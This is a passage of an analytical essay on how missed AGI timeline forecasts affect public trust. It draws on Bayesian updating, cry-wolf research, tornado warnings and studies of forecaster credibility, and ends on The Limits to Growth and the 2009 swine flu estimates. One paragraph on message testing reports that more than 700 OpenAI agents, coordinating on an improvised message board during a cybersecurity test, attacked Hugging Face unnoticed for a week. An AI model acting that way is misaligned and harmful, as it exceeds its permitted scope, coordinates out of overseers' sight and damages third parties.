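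The listener would reach the same 27% by treating the five claims as a single five-year forecast, in which the source gave AGI a 67% chance and the rival about 10%. The number of announcements doesn't change the result, even though five misses sound worse than one. But if the listener misheard each claim as "95%", trust would be below 1% after only two years.

The best-known illustration of this in the AI risk community is a fable, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Spartz, 2022). A boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come, find nothing, and decide he is an alarmist who claimed there was a wolf. Fewer come the second time. The third time there is a wolf, but nobody comes, and it eats them all.

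The formula supports the boy up to a point. If a rival had put the chance of a wolf at 1% each time, two mornings without a wolf should have lowered the villagers' trust in the boy only from 50% to 48%, but a hundred should have lowered it to under 2%. The parable is therefore a good defence of someone who has given a few low-probability warnings, but not of someone who has given hundreds without a wolf appearing.

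In a comment on the parable, Michael Plant pointed out that the debate about extinction is less like one boy than like many boys, each giving a different chance that the wolf will come at some point. This makes it easy to blame one speaker for another's forecast. Suppose ten advocates each plan for AGI in a different year, from 2027 to 2036. Listeners who hear the plans as predictions and treat the advocates as one voice will count ten predictions of when AGI will first arrive. AGI can first arrive in only one year, so at least nine of the predictions must fail. This would be true even if all ten advocates had identical, perfectly accurate timelines and had chosen different years because they were preparing different things.

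If AGI arrives in 2036, the public will have counted nine failures before the one success. By then it may have stopped listening to the tenth advocate, even though that advocate had not been wrong.

Real forecasts are similarly spread out. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and lists other forecasts for comparison. Musk named the end of 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave it about 28%.

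Each forecaster should be judged separately. If 2030 ends without AGI, a critic could say that "they" had promised it for 2026, 2027 and 2030, but Musk's miss in 2026 should count only against Musk. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that Hassabis and Samotsvety are each as likely to be right as a rival who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. After the miss, the reader's confidence should fall from 50% to 36% for Hassabis and to 44% for Samotsvety.

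Counting one forecaster's miss against the others is sometimes partly justified. If ten forecasters relied on the same model of AI progress, and the model contained an error, the failure of one forecast would be evidence against the other nine. But the ten forecasts would then amount to little more than one, so the listener shouldn't subtract trust ten times for the same mistake. A critic who treats the advocates as a single group should judge them on one combined forecast, such as that AGI will probably arrive between 2027 and 2036.

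### When a warning is worth its cost in trust

A speaker also has to decide whether to warn at all. In the earlier example, preparing cost 1 and prevented a loss of 20, so a warning is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 5%. If the estimates are accurate, warnings given at a 10% chance will be wrong nine times in ten. On average, preparing after ten such warnings costs 10 and prevents one loss of 20, so it was right to give all ten, including the nine false alarms.

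The shepherd boy in the fable may have reasoned the same way. Roulston and Smith (2004) estimate in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that sending six villagers up the hill for an hour costs $60 and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

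If false alarms make people stop responding, each one also makes the next warning less useful. Roulston and Smith add this effect to the cost-loss rule through a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. If that rate stays the same whatever the forecaster does, the best threshold for warning is still the cost divided by the loss, because people who ignore half of all warnings halve both the benefit and the cost of each warning.

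The answer changes when compliance depends on the threshold. Roulston and Smith's simplest version assumes that the forecaster's probabilities are accurate, that every probability from 0% to 100% comes up equally often, and that the compliance rate equals the threshold. A forecaster who warns at 5% then gets a response 5% of the time, and one who warns only at 90% gets a response 90% of the time. If responding costs almost nothing, the share of all losses that warnings prevent is

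x × (1 − x²)

where x is the threshold. The first term is the share of warnings that people act on. The second is the share of losses that come after a warning, which shrinks as the forecaster warns less often. At a threshold of 5%, the warnings cover nearly every loss, but hardly anyone responds, so they prevent only 5% of the losses. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. About one warning in five is then false. With the 5% cost-loss ratio of the earlier example, the best threshold is still 58%.

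The result depends heavily on how well listeners tolerate false alarms. When they tolerate most of them and the cost-loss ratio is 1%, Roulston and Smith find that the best warning threshold is about 30%, which cuts the average cost by more than half compared with warning at 1%. If listeners respond only to near-certain warnings and near-certain forecasts are rare, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because there are few warnings that anyone would act on.

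AGI is closer to this last case. The model is about floods and storms, which happen often enough for a forecaster to build a record, while AGI arrives at most once. An adviser who waited for a 58% probability before warning would also stay silent in many cases where preparing is clearly worthwhile. Under the first section's timeline, which gave AGI a 32% chance by 2030, the adviser would say nothing about 2030, even though the preparation would prevent an expected loss more than six times its cost.

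Failing to warn can also reduce trust. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a town that receives flood warnings over a thousand years. Trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or an unannounced flood. In one run, several false alarms within ten years lowered trust so much that a severe flood twelve years later did more damage than it otherwise would have, even though the forecasters had correctly warned of it. The best threshold for issuing a warning was fairly high when the simulated public minded false alarms much more than missed floods, and lower when it minded missed floods more.

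Trust also mattered more where high levees made floods rare, because people there had few memories of floods to keep them prepared, and forecasters had few chances to win back trust. AGI has never arrived, so people have no memories of it, and those who warn about it depend on trust even more. But Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their simple rule for how trust changes, and measuring the size of any cry-wolf effect requires experiments and surveys.

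Roulston and Smith would rather forecasters published only probabilities and left the decisions to others than chose a threshold by guessing how patient the public is. A forecaster who only shouts "wolf" has assumed something about the listeners' costs and how many false alarms they will tolerate. A bare probability avoids both assumptions. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, also found in a laboratory game that flat recommendations to change course were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities. Organisations that have to say "assume 2030" to coordinate their staff can't follow this advice completely, but they can publish the probability beside the instruction.

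### Scoring a projection whose condition failed

When a forecast has a condition, the listener first has to find out whether the condition held. Suppose the source gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of the year and the rival gives it 10%, but both assume that governments don't slow AI development. If governments do slow it, neither has said what would happen, so a year without AGI leaves trust at 50%. If governments don't, trust falls to 40% as before.

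People will argue about whether a slowdown was big enough to count. A listener who thinks the condition was as likely to have held as failed, and who is sure that a real slowdown would have prevented AGI, should lower their trust in the source to about 46%. The condition therefore protects the source's credibility only partly.

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem because they often project how many people will fall ill under different vaccination rates. In *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, Howerton and Lessler (2025) separate two reasons such a projection may differ from what happens. The world may not have followed the scenario, or the model may have been wrong about what the scenario would lead to. Only the second is a fault in the model. The two errors can also cancel out, making a bad model look right. For example, AI 2027's default path could seem accurate if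 progress were naturally faster than its authors expected but a partial pause delayed it by the same amount.

Howerton and Lessler compare three ways of scoring a projection when its exact condition never came about.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest scenario | Compares the outcome with the projection whose assumptions came closest to reality | Confuses a wrong scenario with a wrong model |
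| Rerun the model | Feeds in the conditions that really occurred, measures the errors across many places, and estimates the errors in the original scenarios | The modellers may use what they have learned since |
| Estimate the missing outcome | Uses data from many places to work out what would have happened under the scenario | Depends on a good statistical model of the real world |

Howerton and Lessler tested the methods on simulated epidemics in fifty places, where they could calculate what would have happened under each scenario. Using the nearest scenario gave systematically biased results, and the other two methods were more accurate. They usually prefer the third method, and suggest also using the second where possible.

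The two better methods rely on differences between places, but we can observe the arrival of AGI in only one world. An evaluator could still rerun a timelines model with the computing power companies actually had and check whether it gives the right pace of progress. This works best if the group publishes the model beforehand, so nobody can adjust it afterwards. Evaluators can also score the steps that come before AGI, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they measured progress at about 65% of AI 2027's pace. A scenario whose early steps happen on time deserves some trust even if a later slowdown prevents the rest.

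Howerton and Lessler advise modellers to write the evaluation plan when they design the scenarios, and to choose measurable conditions. The AI Futures Project's condition of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" would be easier to judge if the group had said how many months of delay count as substantial. Without such a rule, supporters and critics can each choose the definition that suits them once they know the result.

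### What the formula leaves out

The calculation needs two probabilities, and listeners often have neither. A newspaper reader who sees "AGI by 2030" has to guess how confident the speaker was, and probably has no rival forecast to compare it with. The example also assumes that either the source or the rival is right. If the true chance was 2%, both were too high, and a listener who moves towards the rival is moving towards a forecast that is better but still poor.

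Someone who was wrong about when AGI would arrive may still be right that it will be dangerous. If they used the same methods to reach both conclusions, listeners may reasonably place less trust in the warning about danger too, but a missed date is much weaker evidence about the danger than about the timing.

Listeners may also have motives, such as a wish to avoid regulation or to see a rival movement embarrassed. But even people without such motives can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that someone who follows Bayes' rule but isn't sure the information is reliable can display a form of confirmation bias. Such a person shifts trust towards whichever account makes the message less surprising. Their example is a work acquaintance who emails to ask for money, a request so unlikely that the recipient starts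 to suspect a scam.

The same can happen when someone announces that AGI has arrived, as Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, did in 2026. Suppose two listeners are each 50% sure that Huang is a reliable judge. Under the coin-toss model, a listener who already thought it 70% likely that AGI had arrived becomes 58% sure of his reliability, while one who thought it 10% likely becomes only 17% sure. They would then disagree about whether a forecaster who had predicted AGI by 2026 was right, even though both had reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs.

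Applying Bayes' rule correctly also requires the listener to remember the forecast. A listener who heard "40%" correctly in 2026 but remembers only "AGI by 2030" will have to guess the probability at the end of 2030. If the guess is 95%, trust will fall to 5%, just as if the listener had misheard the forecast.

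## What studies show about near dates, missed forecasts and trust

The updating formula gives how much trust a listener should withdraw after a missed date. None of the studies below measured how much trust people actually withdraw when a well-known AI date passes. The closest evidence comes from surveys about AI and jobs, and from studies of imaginary floods and share prices and of American tornado warnings.

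### Does an early date make people take AI more seriously?

People who put an early year in a warning often hope it will make the danger feel real. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to read that experts expected "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that was given no date. The text said such AI could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated. They also said how much they worried about this and whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

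According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but they were no more supportive of government action.

Press accounts disagree about which date worried people most. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news story from Menon's university, begins by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* says that 2060 produced more worry than 2026. But even if the 2060 group differed reliably from the control group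 and the 2026 group didn't, the two dated groups might still be too close to tell apart, so the abstract's more cautious summary is more reliable.

Menon and Zhang suspected that people found 2060 easier to believe than 2026. A Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), gives this some support, since many respondents thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away and may well see a 2026 forecast as hype. But Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so their experiment can't show that the early date reduced trust in the experts.

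The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and comparing two of them could easily miss a real difference of five percentage points. Participants read one short text about jobs, which may affect people differently from years of news about extinction. They all read the date as an expert prediction, and nobody was told to *assume* AI by 2026, so the experiment didn't test the effect of planning assumptions.

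### Tests of messages about AI risk

Campaigners have mostly tested which dangers to talk about, not which dates to give. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They asked which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages, fifteen times. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

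This method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if every message works. It also records what people say would move them, which may not be what does. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to the threat being diffuse and distant, but they didn't compare extinction messages that named near and far years. They also suggest that scenarios like AI 2027 feel unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth. Older research on exponential growth makes this explanation plausible, but they didn't test it on the scenario's readers.

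The authors work for the agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. They want stricter rules on AI, so they had no obvious reason to make existential risk look like a weak message.

A forum essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, claims that people's behaviour shows the same pattern. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a local petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, and the residents were defending their own town.

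A pilot experiment by Wilson was more encouraging for people who want to talk about catastrophe. Participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards 79% said they had become more concerned, though only 21% said "much more". Participants reported these changes themselves, just after reading, and many may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. If the effect is real, a good explanation may raise concern more than an early date does.

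Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the most useful message test for this subject. Engagious, a consultancy that refines messages for businesses and issue campaigns, played scripts about AI to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It ran two rounds, one in late July and one in August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each part.

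The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated on an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test, and more than 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to notice. Most dial-test participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers they had earlier treated as conjecture now seemed real.

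The change of example may not explain all of the improvement. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The published summary doesn't include the sample size or say who paid for the work. It calls the script in favour of AI the "opposition" script, so the client probably wanted regulation.

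Still, participants in the July round supported all six proposed safety measures, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People who already accept a precaution don't need to be persuaded that disaster is near, so a campaigner who adds "by 2030" to win them over may gain very little, and will have to defend the date if it passes without a disaster.

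### How people judge a forecaster after a surprise

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance may be right even if the event happens. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) examined how much credibility such a forecaster loses when it does, and whether the wording matters. In the first experiment, 291 people read an expert's forecast that lava from a volcano was "unlikely" to reach a certain distance, that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or both, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after reading that the lava had reached that distance.

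The expert lost credibility in every version, most after saying only "unlikely" and least after giving only a number. People judged the forecast more correct when it was worded "20% likelihood (unlikely)" than when it was just "unlikely", but putting the word first removed most of the benefit of the number.

A second experiment with 243 people, about floods and forest fires, gave similar results and found that a range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility about as well as a flat 20%. The third, with 246 people, found no reliable advantage for a narrower range. Forecasters who are open about how imprecise their estimates are seem to lose no extra credibility for it, at least in this setting.

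Participants' decisions changed less than their opinion of the expert. After the lava had gone further than expected, they leaned somewhat more towards evacuating the next time, and in the other experiments they became willing to pay more for insurance. The wording made no difference to either result. They presumably became more willing to take precautions, even though they trusted the expert less, because they had just seen the disaster happen. After a false alarm, by contrast, they would have had both less trust and less fear.

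A missed AGI date resembles a forecast that an event is likely when the event then doesn't happen. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, included that case. Stating the probability as a number protected credibility only when the probability was low. So if 2030 passes without AGI, a person who said "70% by 2030" can't expect to lose less credibility than one who said "likely".

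### Words that point towards an event or away from it

Jenkins and colleagues suggested that "unlikely" did badly because it draws attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" can describe the same probability but draws attention to the event happening. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality. Jenkins and Harris (2020) later tested its effect directly in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* and found that speakers lost more credibility when their wording had drawn attention to the opposite of what then happened.

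Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested the directionality explanation against a simpler one, that people just prefer numbers. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, a financial adviser either said that a company's stock was unlikely or likely to rise substantially, or gave a low or high percentage chance that it would. The low figure was 20% in one experiment and 25% in the other, and the high figure was 70% or 75%. Participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned how the stock had done, and rated the adviser.

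The table shows the results alongside the corresponding case for AGI. This comparison is an extrapolation, since Collins and Mandel asked only about a stock.

| Forecast | Outcome | Which wording kept more credibility | Corresponding case for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance | Event happens | The number | AGI arrives by 2030 after a 20% forecast |
| Low chance | Event doesn't happen | "Unlikely" | 2030 passes without AGI after a 20% forecast |
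| High chance | Event happens | No clear difference | AGI arrives by 2030 after a 70% forecast |
| High chance | Event doesn't happen | No clear difference | 2030 passes without AGI after a 70% forecast |

Collins and Mandel reproduced the advantage of numbers in the case that Jenkins and colleagues had studied most, but found the reverse when a low-probability event failed to happen. A general preference for numbers would not explain that reversal. In the first experiment, the number's advantage was about 0.96 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), and its disadvantage in the reversed case was 0.80. In the second, the advantage was 0.80 and the disadvantage was 0.46.

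Someone who plans for an early date is usually in the reversed case. Suppose a researcher says in 2026 that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and 2030 passes without it. The more likely outcome has occurred, so the researcher should get some credit. These experiments suggest that the researcher would get less credit than a colleague who had said "AGI by 2030 is unlikely", even if both meant the same thing. Many listeners take a 20% chance to mean that something may well happen.

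The outcome affected the adviser's credibility less when the forecast was a low percentage than in any other combination the experiments tested. Someone who says "20%" therefore stands to lose less credibility if AGI does arrive, but also to gain less if it doesn't. That may be a reasonable trade for a speaker who expects to be wrong in public at some point.

People also disagree about what words like "unlikely" mean. In the second experiment, participants put "unlikely" at 48% on average and "likely" at 63%. The figure for "unlikely" may be this high because some participants gave the probability that the stock would *not* rise. But Jenkins and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people used "unlikely" for outcomes that had never happened. A forecaster who avoids numbers to sound modest can't know which meaning a listener will take away.

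### From forecast to advice, and from advice to forecast

The adviser in Collins and Mandel's experiments never told anyone to buy or not to buy. Participants inferred a recommendation anyway. In the second experiment, they said that words like "unlikely" conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability, while percentages conveyed the probability more clearly. (The paper contradicts itself on a related point. Its results section says that low percentages gave clearer recommendations than "unlikely" did, and its discussion says the opposite, which fits the rest of the argument better.)

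When people had inferred a clear recommendation, the adviser gained credibility if the outcome supported it and lost credibility if it didn't (the correlation was 0.60). After Collins and Mandel controlled for this, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome was barely related to credibility. People judged the adviser by whether following the recommendation would have turned out well, and gave little weight to how good the probability was.

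A listener who judges AI warnings in the same way will ask in 2031 whether the preparations were needed. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, a planner who gave it a 10% chance and a forecaster who gave it 70% will look equally wrong, because both told people to prepare. Under the cost-loss rule, the planner may still have been right to do so, but the participants in these experiments weren't using anything like that rule.

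The experiment is a limited guide to AI warnings because its participants were hoping for a profit, not trying to avoid a disaster. A 20% chance of a gain may leave an investor unsure what to do, but a 20% chance of a flood is clearly a reason to prepare. A flood forecast would therefore imply a clearer recommendation, and the forecaster might lose more credibility if no flood came. Collins and Mandel themselves suggested that people might respond differently to an extreme threat such as a tornado.

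The misunderstanding at issue here also runs in the other direction, when a listener hears the advice "prepare for AGI by 2030" and infers the forecast "AGI is likely by 2030". None of these studies tested that inference. Researchers could easily do so by telling one group that an expert advises preparing for a flood this year and another that the expert considers a flood possible, then asking both groups what probability the expert had in mind. They could repeat the question after telling some participants that preparing costs little. Anyone reasoning by the cost-loss rule would then lower their estimate, because inexpensive precautions are worth taking even against improbable floods. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence for the inference consists of real cases, such as critics reading the 2023 call for a pause as a prediction of disaster.

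### When experts revise a projection

Forecasters can also lose trust by changing their minds in public, as newspapers described Kokotajlo doing. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner's *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) reports five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but when the projection later changed, the gain shrank, and in some cases trust in science fell.

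According to their results, stressing the uncertainty could also reduce trust in some contexts, so an expert may have to choose between losing a little trust now and risking a larger loss later. The choice also depends on how long the expert needs to be believed. False confidence may work for a health official who wants people to stay at home this month, but someone warning about AGI needs people to keep believing them for years.

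Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism of the projections by Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism by Republicans. Both the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen and President Trump's advisers attacked early AI dates, and listeners may have weighed their criticism differently. But the study's participants were judging a disease that was already killing people around them, so even the revised projections concerned something they knew to be real.

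### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The best field evidence on the crying-wolf effect comes from tornado warnings. The United States issues many of them, and about three quarters are false alarms, so researchers can compare places where false alarms are more and less common.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. They estimated that longer notice of a tornado saved about as many people as fewer false alarms did. Forecasters therefore couldn't reduce casualties just by issuing more or fewer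 warnings.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) compared what residents said they did when they received a warning with their county's record of false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) took a similar approach, using four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern states.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn studied the question in the laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads for a series of nights, given a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. They paid a large penalty if they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm.

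| Study | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where false alarms were more common |
| Trainor and colleagues | Residents' reports of taking protective action | Less action where false alarms were more common, but no link with how common people *thought* they were |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Decisions to salt roads | Worse decisions at very high and very low rates of false alarms, and little change from a small reduction |
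| Lim and colleagues | Residents' reports of protective action | No link with the real false-alarm ratio, and *more* action among people who thought it was high |

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can say in a survey that they take shelter when they don't, which makes a modest effect hard to find. Casualty counts avoid that problem, but they depend on much more than whether people obey warnings. If the places with many false alarms also had weaker houses or fewer basements, and the statistical model didn't fully account for this, the results would overstate how many deaths false alarms caused.

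Lim and colleagues also studied only the southeastern states. Residents there have good reason to fear tornadoes, and the counties probably differ less from one another than counties across the whole country do. Both conditions would make an effect harder to detect.

The survey's oddest result is that people who thought false alarms were common took more precautions. This probably doesn't mean that false alarms make people careful, because people who thought the alerts were highly accurate also took more precautions. Residents who follow the weather closely may hear more about false alarms and also take shelter more often. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

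LeClerc and Joslyn could show cause and effect in the laboratory because they set the rate of false alarms themselves. Their participants saw the result of every decision and had nothing else to think about. A crying-wolf effect should be easiest to find under those conditions, yet a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. Very low rates also led to poor decisions. A warning system can reach a very low rate only by issuing no warning in many doubtful cases, and ice forms in some of them.

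LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding a probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than cutting false alarms. Participants who saw the probability followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Someone who sees "30% chance of freezing" beside "salt the roads" can understand why the advice was sensible even if the night stays mild. Collins and Mandel's participants, by contrast, gave less credit to a low number when nothing happened. They judged one forecast from one adviser, while LeClerc and Joslyn's participants had many nights to learn what a probability meant. People judging AGI forecasts will not get that practice, because AGI will not arrive many times.

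Both Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues found that residents' beliefs about how often warnings failed were unrelated to the actual failure rate in their counties. Trainor and colleagues also found that people defined a false alarm very differently. If a tornado touches down in the next town, some will say the warning was right and others will call it a false alarm.

### What carries over to AGI

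The finding about mistaken beliefs probably applies more strongly to AI. A resident who hears several tornado warnings a year has some experience to judge them by. Most people have never checked a forecast about AGI, and learn from headlines, politicians or friends whether past forecasts were wrong. AI risk advocates could therefore have a reputation for crying wolf even if they have given few false alarms, and a good record might do little to improve that reputation. This would explain why the supporter who searched for false alarms in 2025 found many accusations but few examples.

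We can't use the size of the tornado effect to estimate the effect for AGI. Taking shelter takes a family about half an hour each time. A government that prepares for AGI may have to pass unpopular laws or spend money that it could have used elsewhere, so people may forgive fewer false alarms. Even the volcano experiment has this problem. Many participants chose to evacuate because it was "better to be safe than sorry", and as Jenkins and colleagues pointed out, caution had almost no downside for them.

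All these studies also had a clear outcome, because the researchers told participants whether the lava had reached the line. AGI has no agreed threshold. Participants also judged the volcanologist within minutes of reading the exact forecast, while a listener in 2031 will be judging a headline from 2026 that they only half remember.

People warned about AI may also see signs of danger before the forecast date, whereas a town that salts its roads on a mild night sees nothing that justifies the trouble. Someone who was told in 2025 to prepare for AGI by 2030 has since seen AI agents attack Hugging Face. The Engagious groups suggest that an incident like this can make earlier warnings more believable even though AGI hasn't arrived. A missed date might do very little damage to trust in a year full of such incidents, but a great deal after several quiet years.

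None of these studies measured whether people hear "assume AGI by 2030" as a prediction, whether a speaker who says it loses trust if 2030 passes without AGI, or whether that loss spreads to other people who warn about AI. An experiment could test all three by giving people the same date as a planning assumption, a scenario, a 20% forecast or a flat prediction. Researchers would then describe a 2031 without AGI and ask about trust in the speaker, trust in other AI researchers and support for safety measures. The experiment should also include a group that sees only the headline, since most people would see only that.

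A study of a real date would be more convincing, and Menon and Zhang have already run an experiment that could become one. In March 2024 they told one random group of Americans that experts expected transformative AI in 2026, and another that experts expected it in 2060. According to ScienceBlog, they suggest that future researchers question the same people several times. If Menon and Zhang can still reach the people in their experiment in early 2027, they could test whether the 2026 group trusts AI experts less than the 2060 group. Many participants will have forgotten what they read, and after the past year's advances some may think the experts were right.

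## Conditional projections that were remembered as failed predictions

The researcher who feared in 2023 that the alarm about AI had come too early expected it to look as silly in 2028 as *The Limits to Growth* does to many people now. The 1972 book worked out what would happen if growth went on as before, but most people forgot that condition, and critics often say the book predicted that the world would run out of oil by 2000.

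Climate scientists call a claim like this a projection. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do. A projection depends on assumptions, for example about population, technology and emissions, which may or may not come true. If they don't, the projection has neither failed nor been confirmed.

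### The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and industrialists, asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the future of economic growth. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the team's computer model, which linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources and ran from 1900 to 2100. The "standard run" assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy had worked for the past century. In that run, industry grew until resources became so hard to extract that too little investment was left for anything else. Factories then wore out faster than the economy could replace them, farms lost their supplies of fertiliser and machinery, and the population fell.

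In other runs, the team changed the assumptions. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they also cut pollution to a quarter, food ran short. The team concluded that people could still reach a stable and comfortable future by changing course, and would have a better chance if they started early.

The team stated the condition clearly. Their first conclusion was that if present growth trends continued "unchanged", the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, or by about 2072. They said their graphs were "not exact predictions" and deliberately left off the vertical scales. They explained that someone who throws a ball in the air knows it will rise and then fall, but not exactly when it will land.

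The supposed date for the end of oil probably comes from a table of reserves near the start of the book. The team calculated how long each resource would last if consumption kept growing at a steady rate:

years left = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

Here s is the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of use, r is the yearly growth in use, and ln is the natural logarithm. For oil, s was 31 years and r was 3.9%, so the formula gives about 20 years. With five times the reserves, it gives 50 years. A reader who noticed only the 20-year figure would expect oil to run out around 1990. But known reserves include only deposits that companies have found and can extract at a profit, and companies kept finding more.

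Meadows and colleagues warned just after the table that the real supply would depend on prices, mining technology and substitutes. For chromium, the simple formula gave 95 years and their more detailed model gave 125. But some of their wording made the projections easy to mistake for predictions. They called the formula's result the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth.

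Both sides helped obscure that the projections were conditional. The exl.pages.dev encyclopedia article *The Limits to Growth* says that environmental organisations, as well as the media, spread the interpretation that resources were running out, and that the book did little to rule it out. An essay in UnHerd goes too far in the book's defence by saying that it wasn't offering predictions at all. The book called a sudden, uncontrollable decline the "most probable result" if the trends continued, and said that without major change growth would "certainly stop" within the next century. These are firm claims about what follows from the condition, and the book should be judged on them.

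It is too early to say that those claims were wrong. In the standard run, major disruption begins in the first half of this century, according to a fiftieth-anniversary review in Resilience (2022). Chia, who is sympathetic to the book, cites checks by the Australian researcher Graham Turner in 2008 and 2014 as evidence that the world is closely following that run. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found a closer match with two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technological progress.

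These checks are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the runs look much alike until the decline begins, with population and industry both rising. Data up to 2014 can therefore match the standard run without showing that a collapse will follow. The checks do show that the common charge is false, since the book did not put the collapse before 2000.

The book sold 12 million copies in 37 languages, but its reputation suffered. An older warning about scarcity, the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 warning that Britain's coal would run out, may also have harmed its own cause. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) cites the historian Werner Abelshauser, who gives the failure of that warning as one reason renewable energy later got so little support. Oil and gas had filled the gap, so investors saw no urgent need to replace fossil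 fuels.

### The 65,000 flu deaths of 2009

British officials plan for emergencies using a numerical assumption called the "reasonable worst case". In Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), the chair of the House of Commons science committee explains that this means the worst that might realistically happen, rather than what will happen.

On 16 July 2009 England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, briefed the press on the swine flu pandemic. About 30 people in the UK had died of the virus by then. According to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*, the briefing led to reports that 65,000 could die in a worst case. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), Deirdre Hine's independent review for the UK's governments, puts the eventual number at 457.

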